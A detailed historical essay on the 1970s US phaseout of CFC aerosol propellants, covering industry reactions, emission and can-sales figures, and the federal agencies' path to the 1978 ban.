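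DuPont started with two such compounds, FC-22 and FC-142b, because it thought it could obtain them in quantity and they seemed fairly safe to breathe. FC-142b was flammable, which removed one of the main reasons to pay more for it than for butane. Ward said that in trials his company had successfully formulated all the major aerosol products with these compounds. It was still looking for cheaper and better ones. But he advised the cosmetics companies to keep their existing propellants, saying DuPont saw no "good reason at this time to formulate away from" them.

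Some of DuPont's customers were not willing to wait for a replacement. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the market and then the regulators moved too quickly for DuPont to start selling one, and they quote a spokesman who complained that the federal schedule "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products." Even with a successful test formula, DuPont was still a long way from having a factory that could supply the country's hair spray. By the time it could have built one, its customers might have become used to hydrocarbons and pumps.

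### The industry's anger at Sam Johnson

Sam Johnson was unpopular in the aerosol industry. SC Johnson says that other executives called him reckless and irresponsible, and that one argued for waiting for a longer study instead of acting on "emotion." Johnson used to tell a story about a meeting at which another company's chief executive stood up and yelled that Johnson was going to "ruin" the entire industry. The company does not name the man or date the meeting, and people often embellish stories about their critics over time, but there is no particular reason to doubt the anger the story describes.

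The fear was reasonable, because the industry's best defense in 1975 was that no one had proved that CFCs harmed the ozone layer. Now a major aerosol maker was acting as though they might. A hair spray company that used CFCs could not truthfully put SC Johnson's new label on its cans, and shoppers who read the label had a reason to look more closely at other aerosols.

Companies that filled cans for others worried that the public or politicians would give up on spray cans altogether. As drafted, the Nevada bill would have banned every aerosol container after January 1, 1980, whatever the propellant, and its sponsor complained about burns and explosions as well as ozone. Damon Pohl managed Capitol Packaging, a plant in Sparks where about 35 workers filled 14 million containers a year, including hair spray. He told the committee that the bill would put the company completely out of business.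 A plant like his could have survived a switch to hydrocarbons, though it would have been expensive.

SC Johnson's campaign could have helped such companies by telling people that some sprays were safe for the ozone layer, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded everyone. About a quarter of a century after the ban, Dan Minogue, a packaging consultant who was promoting aerosols and had worked for the valve maker Precision Valve, said that much of the American market still believed aerosols contained CFCs. He blamed the ozone crisis for a one-third drop in American aerosols, according to Healthcare Packaging's *a fresh take on aerosols*. It is hard to separate SC Johnson's part in that confusion from everything else Americans heard about sprays.

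Valve makers needed the public to keep buying spray cans but had no stake in CFCs. In May 1977, the month federal agencies announced their timetable for a ban, Robert Abplanalp, who had made millions from his aerosol valve, introduced a new one called Aquasol. Time's *Son of Aerosol* (1977) explains that an ordinary valve brought product and CFC up together through one duct. Aquasol had two ducts, one for butane from the top of the can and one for product mixed with water. They met in a small chamber, where the gas broke the liquid into a spray. Time reported that the mixture would not burn, which might have made butane usable in hair spray. Abplanalp still had to run market tests at that point.

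### Attacks on the scientists

Some people in the industry attacked Rowland and Molina personally. Andersen and colleagues describe personal attacks, blacklisting, and pressure on faculty and students who used their science to argue for a policy. In the best-known example, the trade magazine Aerosol Age supposedly suggested that the two chemists were agents of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Andersen and colleagues cite the Los Angeles Times for this, while *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, by the campaign group the Environmental Investigation Agency, attributes it to The New York Times. Neither quotes the magazine, so it is unclear whether the suggestion was a serious accusation or a joke.

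EIA says that a senior DuPont official dismissed the ozone theory as "pure science fiction" shortly after the company's 1975 advertisements. If so, the remark was much harsher than anything in the advertisements. LitCharts' study guide to *Merchants of Doubt*, a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, says that the aerosol industry funded public relations campaigns and paid a British professor to tour the United States. These accounts are broadly consistent, but they come from the industry's critics and mostly repeat other people's reporting, so the details remain uncertain.

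By the time the ban was close, the industry was resisting less, or resisting elsewhere. The Food and Drug Administration invited comments on its draft impact statement from all six American CFC producers and from the main trade associations for household sprays, cosmetics and chemicals. Hoffmann and Klauder mark only two of the producers, DuPont and Pennwalt, as having replied. None of the three associations replied. They could have lobbied through other channels, and a trade association whose members had already split over CFCs would have found it awkward to speak for them all.

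### What other brands did

Some companies had stopped using aerosols before SC Johnson gave up CFCs. Coffman told the Nevada committee in April 1975 that companies such as Shaklee had already abandoned aerosol containers because of health hazards. Doctors and consumer groups had been worrying for some time about what people inhaled from sprays, and Coffman's remark did not connect Shaklee's decision to ozone. Companies were therefore leaving aerosols for more than one reason.

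Gillette was the most important company to follow SC Johnson. Time reported in May 1977 that Gillette and some other manufacturers had begun switching to pumps in 1976, "anticipating the federal fluorocarbon ban." According to Andersen and colleagues, SC Johnson, followed by Gillette and Mennen, sold ozone-safe alternatives and advertised against CFC products so successfully that almost every American company switched before the ban. They don't say when Mennen switched or describe its product.

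Bristol-Myers kept selling aerosol antiperspirant but changed the gas in the can. In a television commercial held by Oddball Films, a film archive, the announcer says the company's Ultra Ban II aerosol "left out gases that harm the environment." This was a stronger statement than the one on SC Johnson's label, which used the word "claimed." But the commercial mentioned the environment in only one clause and was mostly about staying dry. It is undated, so it's unclear whether Bristol-Myers ran it while CFCs were still legal or after the law required the change.

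Armour-Dial advertised a roll-on without mentioning the ozone layer. Its advertisement in The News Argus (1978), copyrighted 1977, promised a strong formula and the economy "you expect from a roll-on." Roll-ons avoided the argument about propellants, and by selling non-aerosol antiperspirants, deodorant companies were partly returning to what they knew. *Antiperspirant Testing Technology* notes that lotions, creams, sticks and powders had led the market until about 1960, when sprays began to change it.

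Not every product without CFCs was a response to the ozone warning. In the first half of 1973, a year before Rowland and Molina published, Gillette was already asking Union Carbide, a CFC producer, for help with blends that could replace pure CFC propellant in products sold abroad. Such blends could save money or improve a spray, and companies would have kept experimenting with them even if no one had raised concerns about the ozone layer.

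Companies that introduced a pump or a roll-on did not necessarily stop selling CFC sprays. Time wrote that Gillette had begun switching, which suggests that the old cans were still on sale. When the ban took effect, the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) told consumers that they might not notice any difference, because many producers had already changed to other gases or pumps. Yet aerosols released about 300 million pounds of CFCs in 1977, so many companies must have kept selling CFC sprays. It is much harder to establish which brands these were and how long each sold both versions.

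### Whether they were following SC Johnson

Maxwell and Briscoe say other companies followed SC Johnson's example, while *Time* says Gillette and others were anticipating a ban. Both accounts could be true, but the first gives SC Johnson much more credit.

For Gillette, Time's explanation deserves more weight. It was written within a year or so of the decision, and by 1976 Gillette had good reason to prepare for restrictions. Oregon had banned CFC sprays, New York had passed a law requiring labels on them, and a federal task force had suggested national restrictions by January 1978. Falling sales gave Gillette another reason, since Time also reported that the controversy had hurt all aerosols, including the majority that no longer contained CFCs.

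Gillette's choice of a pump also suggests that it was worried about its customers and the law more than it was trying to match SC Johnson, though it doesn't rule out SC Johnson's influence. SC Johnson's message was that shoppers could trust a spray can if it had the right gas in it. A company that expected this message to work, and had a gas that suited its product, could have copied the label. A pump avoided the propellant question entirely and protected Gillette even if shoppers gave up spray cans for good. But it also gave up the fine spray that had made aerosols popular, as Time pointed out.

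Gillette and SC Johnson were not close competitors in the United States, since Gillette sold mostly personal care products and SC Johnson mostly household ones. Pledge's new label did not cost Gillette deodorant customers. If SC Johnson influenced Gillette, it probably did so indirectly, by making the ozone warning look respectable and by showing that a large company could stop using CFCs and stay in business. A Gillette executive might well have used that example in an argument with colleagues, but no one has produced a letter or memo that shows this.

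### Retailers

There is very little evidence about how stores responded. Maxwell and Briscoe cover the actions of consumer-products companies, state legislatures, Congress and federal agencies in 1975, but name no store chain that removed CFC sprays or promoted the alternatives. Andersen and colleagues mention boycotts and bans in Oregon and the cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor, but these were actions by shoppers and governments. Some chain may well have acted without publicity, for example by cutting its orders for hair spray.

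In Nevada, the sponsor of an aerosol bill told the committee that he had received many telegrams from retail merchants and the Las Vegas Chamber of Commerce about an amendment he was suggesting. The bill originally made it illegal to possess an aerosol can for use, and he proposed changing this to possession for sale. The Nevada Legislature's minutes don't record what the merchants thought. The merchants had reason to object to either version, since both would have stopped them from selling sprays of any kind.

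A rule against CFCs alone would have bothered retailers much less than a broader one, and they could leave the argument over it to manufacturers. A store could replace a spray with a roll-on, often from the same company, and sell it from the same shelf. Unsold stock was not much of a problem under the federal plan either. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced the proposed phaseout in 1977, it said that cans already on the market at the final deadline in April 1979 would not have to be recalled.

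### Who took the sales SC Johnson gave up

Competitors had little opportunity to take SC Johnson's American customers, because the company changed the propellant and kept selling the polish. No source reports that a competitor won those customers with a CFC version. The company claims instead that it was well established in CFC-free products by the time others caught up.

SC Johnson says it left the British antiperspirant market, where rivals' products would be expected to have replaced its own, but it does not say who got the business. Roberts's figures for the whole British aerosol market offer a rough clue. Personal care sprays other than hair spray, a category that also included pharmaceuticals, made up 16 percent of the aerosols filled in Britain in 1975 and 14 percent in 1979.

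The decline would probably have been larger if the leading antiperspirant had disappeared and its customers had all switched to sticks and roll-ons. The small drop is more consistent with other companies filling most of the gap, probably using CFCs. But this evidence is weak, because the category also included colognes, whose strong sales could have hidden a fall in antiperspirants, and SC Johnson has never said how many cans it sold or exactly when it stopped. Without those details, or a competitor's sales records from the same years, nobody can say how much of SC Johnson's reduction in CFC use in Britain was offset by other companies' aerosols.

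## How far the US market left CFCs before the ban

CFC emissions from American aerosols fell 41 percent, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The EPA published these figures on October 15, 1978, the day CFC producers had to stop making the gases for most sprays. Companies and their customers had therefore cut their use of CFC sprays substantially before any federal rule required it.

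CFC use in aerosols could fall because people bought fewer cans, for example by switching from spray deodorant to a roll-on, or because companies replaced CFCs with other propellants such as butane. The surviving figures allow a rough separation of the two effects, and they suggest that lost sales reduced CFC use more than new propellants did.

### Cans and CFCs year by year

Roberts gives the number of aerosols filled in the United States each year. No similar series exists for the CFCs in them, but the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has published world production of CFC-11, one of the two main propellants. Those figures include other countries and other uses, mainly foam, so they are only a rough guide to CFC use in American aerosols.

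| Year | US cans filled (millions) | Change from previous year | CFCs released by US aerosols (million lb) | World CFC-11 production (million lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 2,823 | 0% | | 677 |
| 1973 | 2,902 | +3% | 511 | 770 |
| 1974 | 2,722 | −6% | | 815 |
| 1975 | 2,354 | −14% | | 692 |
| 1976 | 2,295 | −3% | | 749 |
| 1977 | 2,150 | −6% | about 300 | 707 |
| 1978 | 2,231 | +4% | | 681 |

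The fall in CFCs looks a little larger when measured from 1973 than from 1972. The federal task force published one estimate that American aerosols used about 455 million pounds of CFCs in 1972, and another that they used 527 million pounds in 1973. From 1972 to 1977, the fall was about a third.

Different people compiled the two estimates, so some of the 16 percent rise between them may not be real. But CFC use could well have jumped in 1973. ToxicDocs' *Aerosol Propellants Technical Service Summary* (1973), which covers the first half of that year, reports that fillers had been blending CFC-12 with vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, and that some plants had acute difficulties when vinyl chloride was withdrawn as a propellant. Some of those plants may have replaced it with more CFC.

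The largest drop probably came in 1975. World use of CFCs fell by about 15 percent that year, and all of the decrease was in the United States, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*. UNEP's figures for CFC-11 also show a 15 percent drop. Since the United States accounted for about half of world use, American use must have fallen by roughly 30 percent.

Aerosols can't have caused all of that drop. They made up a little over half of American CFC use, so the amount used in them would have had to fall by more than half in one year, and the EPA's figures show a smaller fall than that over four years. The recession probably also reduced sales of refrigeration equipment and foam, and some CFC buyers may have used up stocks before ordering more.

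Resources also wrote that use continued to fall in 1976, but world production of CFC-11 rose by 8 percent that year. Restocking or greater use in foam could explain the difference.

### Fewer cans and less CFC in each

The amount released is the number of cans multiplied by the CFC in the average can:

CFC released = cans × CFC per average can

People at the time used round figures of about 3.0 billion cans a year before the controversy and 2.4 billion in 1977. By those figures, the number of cans fell by 20 percent and the average amount of CFC per can fell by about 27 percent, so the change in contents appears to account for more of the drop in CFC use.

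But the 2.4 billion figure, which the federal agencies used in May 1977, was probably out of date. It is close to Roberts's count for 1975. His counts for the right years change the result:

| | 1973 | 1977 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cans filled | 2,902 million | 2,150 million | −26% |
| CFC per average can | 2.8 ounces | 2.2 ounces | −21% |
| CFC released | 511 million lb | about 300 million lb | −41% |

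The two percentages don't add up to 41 because the second reduction applies to a smaller number of cans. The EPA rounded its 1977 figure. CFC per can fell by 23 percent if the true amount was 290 million pounds, or by 18 percent if it was 310 million.

Part of the 21 percent fall in CFC per can came from a change in which cans people bought, rather than from companies changing propellants. Hair sprays contained a lot of CFCs and furniture polishes almost none, so if shoppers gave up hair spray but kept buying polish, the average would fall even if no company changed a formula.

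Hair sprays and other personal products, which Roberts groups with pharmaceuticals, fell from 48 percent of American aerosols in 1970 to 42 percent in 1976. He says most of that decline was in antiperspirants and deodorants. By 1980 the combined share was 33 percent.

By a rough calculation, changes in sales alone would explain around four-fifths of the fall in aerosol CFC releases between 1973 and 1977. The calculation assumes that the 1970 share still held in 1973 and that the 1976 share held in 1977. Personal products released 93 percent of aerosol CFCs, so a personal spray released about 5.5 ounces on average in 1973 and any other spray about 0.4 ounces. If those amounts had stayed the same while sales changed, total releases would have fallen to about 340 million pounds by 1977. Changes in propellant, including blends of CFCs with hydrocarbons, would then account for only about another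 40 million pounds of the reduction.

The four-fifths figure is uncertain because the shares come from neighboring years and the task force counted slightly more cans as personal products than Roberts did. Even if the mix of products had not changed, the drop in the number of cans would have lowered releases to about 380 million pounds, accounting for more than three-fifths of the fall.

Companies could have caused some of these lost sales themselves. The calculation can't separate deodorant customers whom Gillette moved from a spray to a pump from shoppers who gave up sprays on their own. It does show that the American market moved away from CFCs mainly by using fewer spray cans, while SC Johnson kept the cans and changed the gas. Household sprays of all brands together released only about 15 million pounds of CFCs in 1973, so SC Johnson's example would have had to influence other kinds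 of product to make much difference to the total.

### How many cans contained CFCs

In April 1975 Brad Stone, an intern for the Nevada assemblyman who wanted to ban aerosols, told a committee that about 80 percent of aerosol containers used gases of the kind sold as Freon. Two years later, the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced that the proposed federal ban would affect between a third and a half of the cans sold. These figures suggest that roughly half of all CFC cans had disappeared by then.

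Stone's figure was probably wrong. The Nevada Legislature's minutes give no source for it, and DuPont told the federal task force at about the same time that CFCs were the propellant in 50 to 60 percent of aerosols. DuPont also estimated that CFCs made up about 75 percent of all propellant by weight. Stone may have mistaken a figure like this for the share of cans that used CFCs.

DuPont's two percentages are compatible if a can with CFCs held two to three times as much propellant by weight as a can without them. That is plausible because CFCs are much denser than hydrocarbons, and because hair sprays and deodorants used a lot of propellant.

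The federal estimate of a third to a half seems to be a count of cans. The commission said that products without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less, and that a ban could save consumers $58 million to $240 million a year. Dividing the savings by the price differences gives about 700 million to 1.3 billion cans, or 30 to 53 percent of the 2.4 billion in the announcement.

(The commission also said that the Food and Drug Administration regulated about 85 percent of the products with CFC propellants. This is lower than the 93 percent for personal products because it counts products, while the 93 percent is a share of the CFC released.)

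CFCs were in 50 to 60 percent of aerosol cans in early 1975 and in a third to a half of them in 1977. The share could have stayed at 50 percent or fallen by almost half, from 60 percent to a third. The true 1977 share was slightly higher than the federal estimate, which left out exempt products such as asthma inhalers.

The cans that still used CFCs apparently held about as much CFC as before. Dividing the CFC released by the likely number of CFC cans gives 4.7 to 5.6 ounces per can in 1973 and 4.5 to 6.7 ounces in 1977. The ranges are wide, but they give no sign that companies were putting much less CFC in each can.

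### Claims of a nearly complete switch

The EPA claimed that many American companies switched before the ban. Andersen and colleagues state that almost every company did, which is hard to reconcile with the 1977 figure of 300 million pounds of CFCs.

Most companies could have left CFCs before the ban even if most CFC use continued, because hundreds of small brands might have switched while a few large makers of hair spray and deodorant still used most of the gas. Companies could also have switched in the last months before December 15, 1978, when they had to stop filling most sprays with CFCs. But they would have been preparing for the legal deadline by then, so late switches would not show that the market had already abandoned CFCs by choice.

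In the student journal Flux, Gill's *Lessons from Montréal* makes a larger claim, that by 1977 American demand for aerosol products such as hair spray had fallen 66 percent from its highs before 1974. Gill cites the diplomat Richard Benedick's history of the ozone negotiations. A fall that large would have left fewer than a billion cans, but Roberts counts 2.15 billion. Applied to CFCs, the same percentage would have left about 174 million pounds, a little over half of what aerosols were still releasing.

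Hair spray alone does not rescue the claim. Roberts's shares imply that companies filled about 600 million cans of it in 1970 and 500 million in 1976. Sales would have had to collapse in the following year, and hair spray still made up 18 percent of a similar total in 1980. The 66 percent might describe one kind of product, such as antiperspirant made with CFCs, but it is far too high for the market as a whole. (Gill also dates the Montreal Protocol to 1986, a year too early.)

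The EPA's 41 percent fits the other evidence much better. In 1977 the federal agencies expected a ban to remove about 60 percent of the country's CFC emissions. If refrigeration, foam and other uses still released about 175 million pounds, as in the task force's estimate, then 300 million pounds from aerosols would have been 63 percent of the total. This check is not fully independent, because the agencies may have used the same data for both estimates.

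### What turned people against sprays

Many Americans first heard about the ozone warning in September 1974. A local newspaper article in the Ann Arbor District Library's archive reported "no sign of panic in the streets" but said that people had learned of a new danger on September 11. Coverage was much bolder by the following June, when Science News ran the headline "End of Aerosol Age? Federal Report Says Probably" (1975). According to Gill, even Sports Illustrated covered the subject prominently.

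*Resources* attributed the fall in CFC use to "adverse publicity". The task force was less sure. It could not tell whether aerosol can sales had dropped in 1974 because consumers were worried, because the economy was in a slump, or because the market had stopped growing now that most people who wanted sprays already bought them.

Some worries about aerosols had nothing to do with ozone. In June 1975, Press' *Aerosol Sprays Safety call in U.S* (1975) reported that the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, wanted a general warning on aerosols because people breathed in fine droplets of chemicals in small rooms such as bathrooms. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had been studying some petitions against sprays for as long as two years, so the first came before Rowland and Molina's paper.

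Other critics thought sprays were poor value. A student-based consumer group said buyers were being cheated because up to 95 percent of what they paid for might be propellant, according to a wire report in the Nevada committee's file. That would have been an extreme case, but the complaint was probably more persuasive during a recession. A pump or a CFC-free can was usually cheaper, so people could save money while protecting the ozone layer.

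David Inwood, who attended the Nevada hearing for a trucking company but said he was speaking as a citizen, told the committee that he did not want to go back to a shaving brush and that his wife was not eager to give up her hair spray. Many Americans evidently agreed, since they were still buying about ten aerosols per person each year in the late 1970s.

Shoppers in Oregon and a few university cities joined organized boycotts of sprays, but no one seems to have counted them or estimated the lost sales. Gill's one detailed example of a successful boycott concerns McDonald's packaging, not sprays. None of these accounts cites an opinion poll, so there is no direct way to tell how many people stopped buying sprays because of concern about ozone.

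Roberts calculates that yearly aerosol consumption in the United States fell from 12.6 cans per person in the first half of the 1970s to 9.7 in the second half, while in Britain it rose from 6.7 to 9.6. Britain had a severe recession too, which is some evidence that the economy was not the main reason Americans gave up sprays. In Canada, where people saw much of the same news as Americans, consumption grew until 1974 and then fell quickly until 1977.

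The comparison is weaker because the British market was less mature than the American one. Americans already bought nearly twice as many cans per person, so British sales had more room to grow regardless of public opinion about ozone. The Canadian figures are more convincing because consumption there fell even though Canadians had been buying only 7.3 cans each.

Federal warning labels came too late to have caused the decline. The Food and Drug Administration required them on aerosol foods, drugs and cosmetics shipped after October 1977. The Consumer Product Safety Commission did not seek public comment on a proposal for the same warning until April 1977.

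### When the decline began

American aerosol production was already falling when SC Johnson made its announcement on June 17, 1975. Production probably peaked in 1973, as Roberts's table shows, although his text says 1972. The trade association's count, which the task force reproduced, also rose between 1972 and 1973. Roberts lists the same total for 1971 and 1972, so one of those numbers may be a copying error.

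Market growth had slowed before anyone worried about ozone. The task force reported that the market grew by 10.5 percent in 1972 but only about 4 percent in 1973. The market for hair spray, the largest source of aerosol CFCs, had stopped growing. The trade association counted 490 million cans in 1970 and 460 million in both 1972 and 1973.

The industry apparently expected modest growth to continue. The association's figures for 1974 add up to about 2.97 billion non-food cans, which must have been a forecast, because companies filled 2.72 billion cans of all kinds that year. That was 180 million fewer than in 1973.

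The ozone warning can explain only part of this first drop. If the public learned of it on September 11, about 16 weeks of the year remained. To lower the year's total by 6 percent in that time, the news would have had to cut production by about 20 percent almost at once. Production in 1975, after many more months of publicity, was only 19 percent below its 1973 level. The recession, or the slowdown that had already begun, probably caused much of the 1974 drop.

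The steepest drop came in 1975, when production fell by another 368 million cans. SC Johnson made its announcement on June 17 of that year, and yearly totals can't show how much of the fall came before it. But Gill cites a New York Times article from June 22 which reported that some chemical producers had had to cut CFC output by 40 percent for lack of demand. If Gill describes the article correctly, the cuts must have started well before the announcement, since sales could hardly have fallen that far in five days. Time wrote in May 1977 that the spray can had seemed to be dying out for two years, which also places the start of the trouble around 1975.

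Yearly production of aerosol cans fell by 752 million between 1973 and 1977. About a quarter of that decline came in 1974, about half in 1975, and the rest over the next two years. Production rose in 1978, before companies had to stop filling cans with CFCs.

The can counts do not show when companies changed propellants, and there is no official figure for aerosol CFCs between 1973 and 1977. Companies could have made most of the changes before June 1975 or after it. SC Johnson's example was more likely to affect other companies' choice of propellant than the number of cans people bought, so CFC figures for the missing years would be the most useful for judging its influence.

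## How federal agencies arrived at the 1978 ban

In November 1974, seven months before SC Johnson's announcement, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC spray cans immediately. The ozone warning had reached the newspapers barely two months earlier. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975), NRDC cited a study by Michael McElroy of Harvard University, who predicted that if CFC use continued at the same rate, the ozone layer would shrink by 10 percent within 15 years and skin cancer would rise by 20 percent.

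The federal task force later used the same ratio of ozone loss to skin cancer, but it expected ozone loss to be much slower. McElroy probably assumed that CFC use would keep growing at the same rate, while the task force assumed that releases would stay constant.

NRDC had also gone to an agency with little power over the problem. The Commission could regulate the propellants in household cleaners, air fresheners and paints. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated food, drugs and cosmetics, which included deodorants and hair sprays, and the EPA regulated pesticides. The products under the Commission's authority released well under a tenth of all CFC propellant, so most of the emissions would have continued even if it had granted NRDC's request immediately.

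The Commission put off its answer until the task force had finished its work. NRDC sued on May 30, 1975, to force a decision.

### The task force's case for acting early

The task force reported in June 1975, after about a dozen federal departments and agencies had spent four months reviewing the research. It estimated the ozone loss and argued that governments should handle slow, hidden hazards differently from ordinary ones. In the law review article *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, Schulz (1975) thought this argument mattered well beyond CFCs.

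When food is contaminated or a car is faulty, people get hurt soon afterward and complain. Damage from CFCs would take decades to appear, so public concern was a poor guide to the danger. The people who enjoyed the sprays might not be the ones who got skin cancer. Waiting until instruments could measure the damage would also make it worse. The task force concluded that once officials had "reasonable assurance" that the effects would occur, they should treat those effects "as if they were occurring today."

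The task force's report nevertheless recommended waiting for a National Academy of Sciences study that was due in less than a year. It said the agencies should start writing rules to restrict CFCs if the Academy confirmed the danger. Schulz thought this contradicted the rest of the report's argument, because the Academy was also only reviewing existing research. He guessed that the delay was a compromise between agencies that wanted to act immediately and agencies that wanted proof of harm first. On the day the report came out, however, the chemical industry accused the task force of prejudging the issue.

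Schulz also doubted that a ban would survive in court. In January 1975 a federal appeals court had overturned EPA limits on lead in gasoline, saying that the only convincing proof of future harm was "what has occurred in the past." The court had since withdrawn that opinion, and another court had upheld very strict limits on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride. But vinyl chloride had already killed workers, whereas no one could identify a person whom CFCs in the stratosphere had harmed. Schulz thought new legislation might be necessary but expected industry opposition to keep Congress from passing it.

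Oregon had already passed a ban on CFC aerosols, but it could do little on its own to protect the ozone layer. The state had about 1 percent of the country's population, so its ban could have reduced the world's CFC releases by about a quarter of 1 percent.

### The Commission's refusal

The Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected NRDC's petition by a vote of 3 to 2. It informally announced the decision on July 10, 1975, about three weeks after SC Johnson's announcement. The Commission could regulate the propellants in products such as SC Johnson's polishes and air fresheners.

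The majority relied on the task force's advice to wait for the Academy's report, expected the following spring. It denied the petition "without prejudice," so NRDC could try again. The first practical effect of the task force's report was to give a regulator a reason not to act, although the task force had meant it as a case for acting before the harm appeared.

The FDA had authority over most of the CFC sprays. Schulz reported that it had already begun proceedings on food, drug and cosmetic aerosols by the time the Commission refused.

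### What the Academy advised

The Academy published its findings in September 1976, several months late. It estimated that if CFC releases continued at the 1973 rate, they would eventually destroy between 2 and 20 percent of the ozone, most likely about 7 percent. The task force had given almost the same central estimate 15 months earlier.

The Academy still recommended waiting up to two more years, because the loss would build up slowly. It expected the loss to grow by only about 0.1 percent a year at first and to reach 3.5 percent after 50 years. Resources reported the Academy's calculation that if the world halved its CFC use in 1979 instead of 1977, the ozone loss at any later date would be greater by no more than one-sixth of 1 percent. The Academy thought this extra loss might cause fewer than five additional deaths a year, more than a century later.

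That makes the delay seem almost harmless, partly because the calculation counted deaths and most skin cancers are not fatal. By the task force's ratio, a lasting ozone loss of one-sixth of 1 percent would add about 1,000 skin cancers a year in the United States. But even this was a small harm to accept if two years of research could show whether a ban was necessary.

The Academy was counting on new measurements in the stratosphere to help settle the details of any restrictions. "Neither the needed timing nor the needed severity can be reasonably specified today," it wrote.

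### Why the agencies went ahead

Within a month, federal agencies began announcing plans to phase out CFC sprays. The FDA proposed to ban CFC propellants in hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants, and the EPA said it would end nonessential uses in the products it regulated, mainly pesticides. On November 24 the Consumer Product Safety Commission reversed itself and granted NRDC's petition. It said that certain CFC propellants appeared to present an unreasonable risk to consumers, and that no safety standard short of a ban could protect them adequately. All three agencies had committed themselves by December 3, when, according to EPA's *Ozone Depletion*, EPA head Russell Train made a statement at a public meeting on CFCs.

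The FDA explained its reasons most fully in the preamble to its final rule. The Reagan Library folder *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* contains this rule and the other notices that the agencies published on March 17, 1978. The FDA accepted that the science was uncertain, but it acted because the best estimates showed that CFCs would reduce ozone, it considered the eventual consequences unacceptable, and no one could say when scientists would settle the remaining questions.

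The agencies disagreed with the Academy less than it seemed, because writing a federal rule takes a long time and the first deadline was not until October 1978, just over two years after the Academy's report. The FDA pointed out that its deadlines fell after the longest delay the Academy had recommended, and promised to postpone or withdraw the rule if new research justified it. If the agencies had waited two years before starting to write rules, companies could probably have kept filling CFC cans until about 1980.

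By starting early, the agencies also changed what would happen if the research proved inconclusive. CFC sprays would come off the market unless someone produced a reason to keep them, whereas the Academy's plan would have left them on sale while officials decided what to do.

The new research strengthened the case for a ban, the opposite of what DuPont's Richard Ward had expected. In 1977 scientists at a NASA workshop estimated that continued releases at the 1975 rate would eventually destroy 10.8 to 16.5 percent of the ozone, about twice the Academy's figure. The estimate was higher mainly because a new laboratory measurement of one reaction showed that chlorine destroys ozone more effectively than the earlier models had assumed.

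This was partly luck, since a single measurement could have moved the estimate just as far the other way. In a December 1977 update, the Academy acknowledged that major upheavals had dominated recent work on stratospheric chemistry.

The American Chemical Society objected, telling the FDA that no one had ever before based a regulation on an "unverified scientific projection." The FDA replied that scientists inside and outside the industry had examined the models closely and confirmed parts of them, and that the law did not require it to wait until people were hurt.

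### What the Toxic Substances Control Act added

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in the autumn of 1976, although Schulz had expected it to reject the law. Until then, the agencies could regulate CFC sprays only as products, each within its own jurisdiction. The act allowed the EPA to restrict a chemical itself, from manufacture onward, if the agency found that the chemical presented an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

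This let the EPA take over the Commission's part of the job. The Commission had agreed in November 1976 to drop its own ban if the EPA acted soon enough, and it never issued one. EPA (1993) states that all three agencies acted to ban CFC propellants on March 17, 1978, but the Commission said in its notice that day only that the EPA's rule had made a separate ban unnecessary.

The new law excluded food, drugs and cosmetics, and several companies and trade groups objected when the EPA proposed to stop the manufacture of CFCs for all nonessential sprays. The EPA largely agreed and narrowed its rule. The FDA therefore had to regulate hair sprays and deodorants under its own law. That law gave it no direct control over CFC factories, so it declared that any food, drug, cosmetic or medical device with a CFC propellant was "adulterated and/or misbranded," and therefore illegal, unless the agency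 had exempted it.

In 1975, the FDA already had the power to ban CFC propellants in the products it regulated, which accounted for more than nine-tenths of CFC propellant use. It could have tried to end most of that use without waiting for Congress. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was more important for regulating the other sprays and for coordinating the FDA's rules with the EPA's.

Congress gave the EPA another power in August 1977, when it amended the Clean Air Act. CFC companies had supported a different version of the amendments. The one that passed required the EPA to propose rules for anything it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger public health. It also let the agency finish its aerosol ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act.

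Once the EPA had regulated a chemical under the Act, a state could generally adopt only identical requirements or ban the chemical's use altogether. The federal rule therefore left room for a law like Oregon's, but it prevented other states from writing their own intermediate rules for the same products.

### Warning labels and the 1977 proposal

The agencies required warning labels before they banned CFC aerosols. The FDA's rule took effect at the end of October 1977 and the Commission's on February 20, 1978, less than ten months before companies had to stop filling the cans. The EPA ordered pesticide makers to identify CFCs on their labels.

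The Consumer Product Safety Commission said the labels would encourage people to cut back voluntarily during the mandatory phaseout. SC Johnson had used its label to reassure shoppers that its cans contained no CFCs, but now companies would have to put a warning on cans that contained them.

On May 13, 1977, the FDA and EPA published their proposals for the ban. They allowed about two months for comments, and the EPA held a hearing in August. Most of the people who sent the FDA general comments supported the ban. Some were angry that their children might suffer so that other people could have a more convenient spray.

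Industry mostly asked for more time. A major CFC producer wanted the FDA to delay its final rule until June 1978 so the Academy could review the latest data, but it did not ask for later deadlines. Other comments proposed moving the deadline for nonessential sprays to December 1980.

One reason for the proposed longer delay was that DuPont and others hoped to have new propellants ready by late 1979. The FDA rejected the delay partly because the two leading candidates, FC-22 and FC-142b, had caused mutations in bacteria in the Ames test, a common screening test for chemicals that might cause cancer. DuPont and Allied Chemical had recommended against using either compound in consumer sprays until further tests showed they were safe. If the FDA had granted the delay, companies might have waited for propellants they could not use.

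### The final rules

The final rules kept the three dates from the 1977 proposal, but the dates did not apply to every product in the same way.

| Deadline | Products regulated by the EPA | Products regulated by the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 1978 | Producers stop making CFCs for these sprays | No separate deadline |
| December 15, 1978 | Fillers stop putting CFCs into cans | Companies stop making or packing CFC sprays |
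| April 15, 1979 | No separate deadline | Companies stop introducing finished CFC sprays into interstate commerce |

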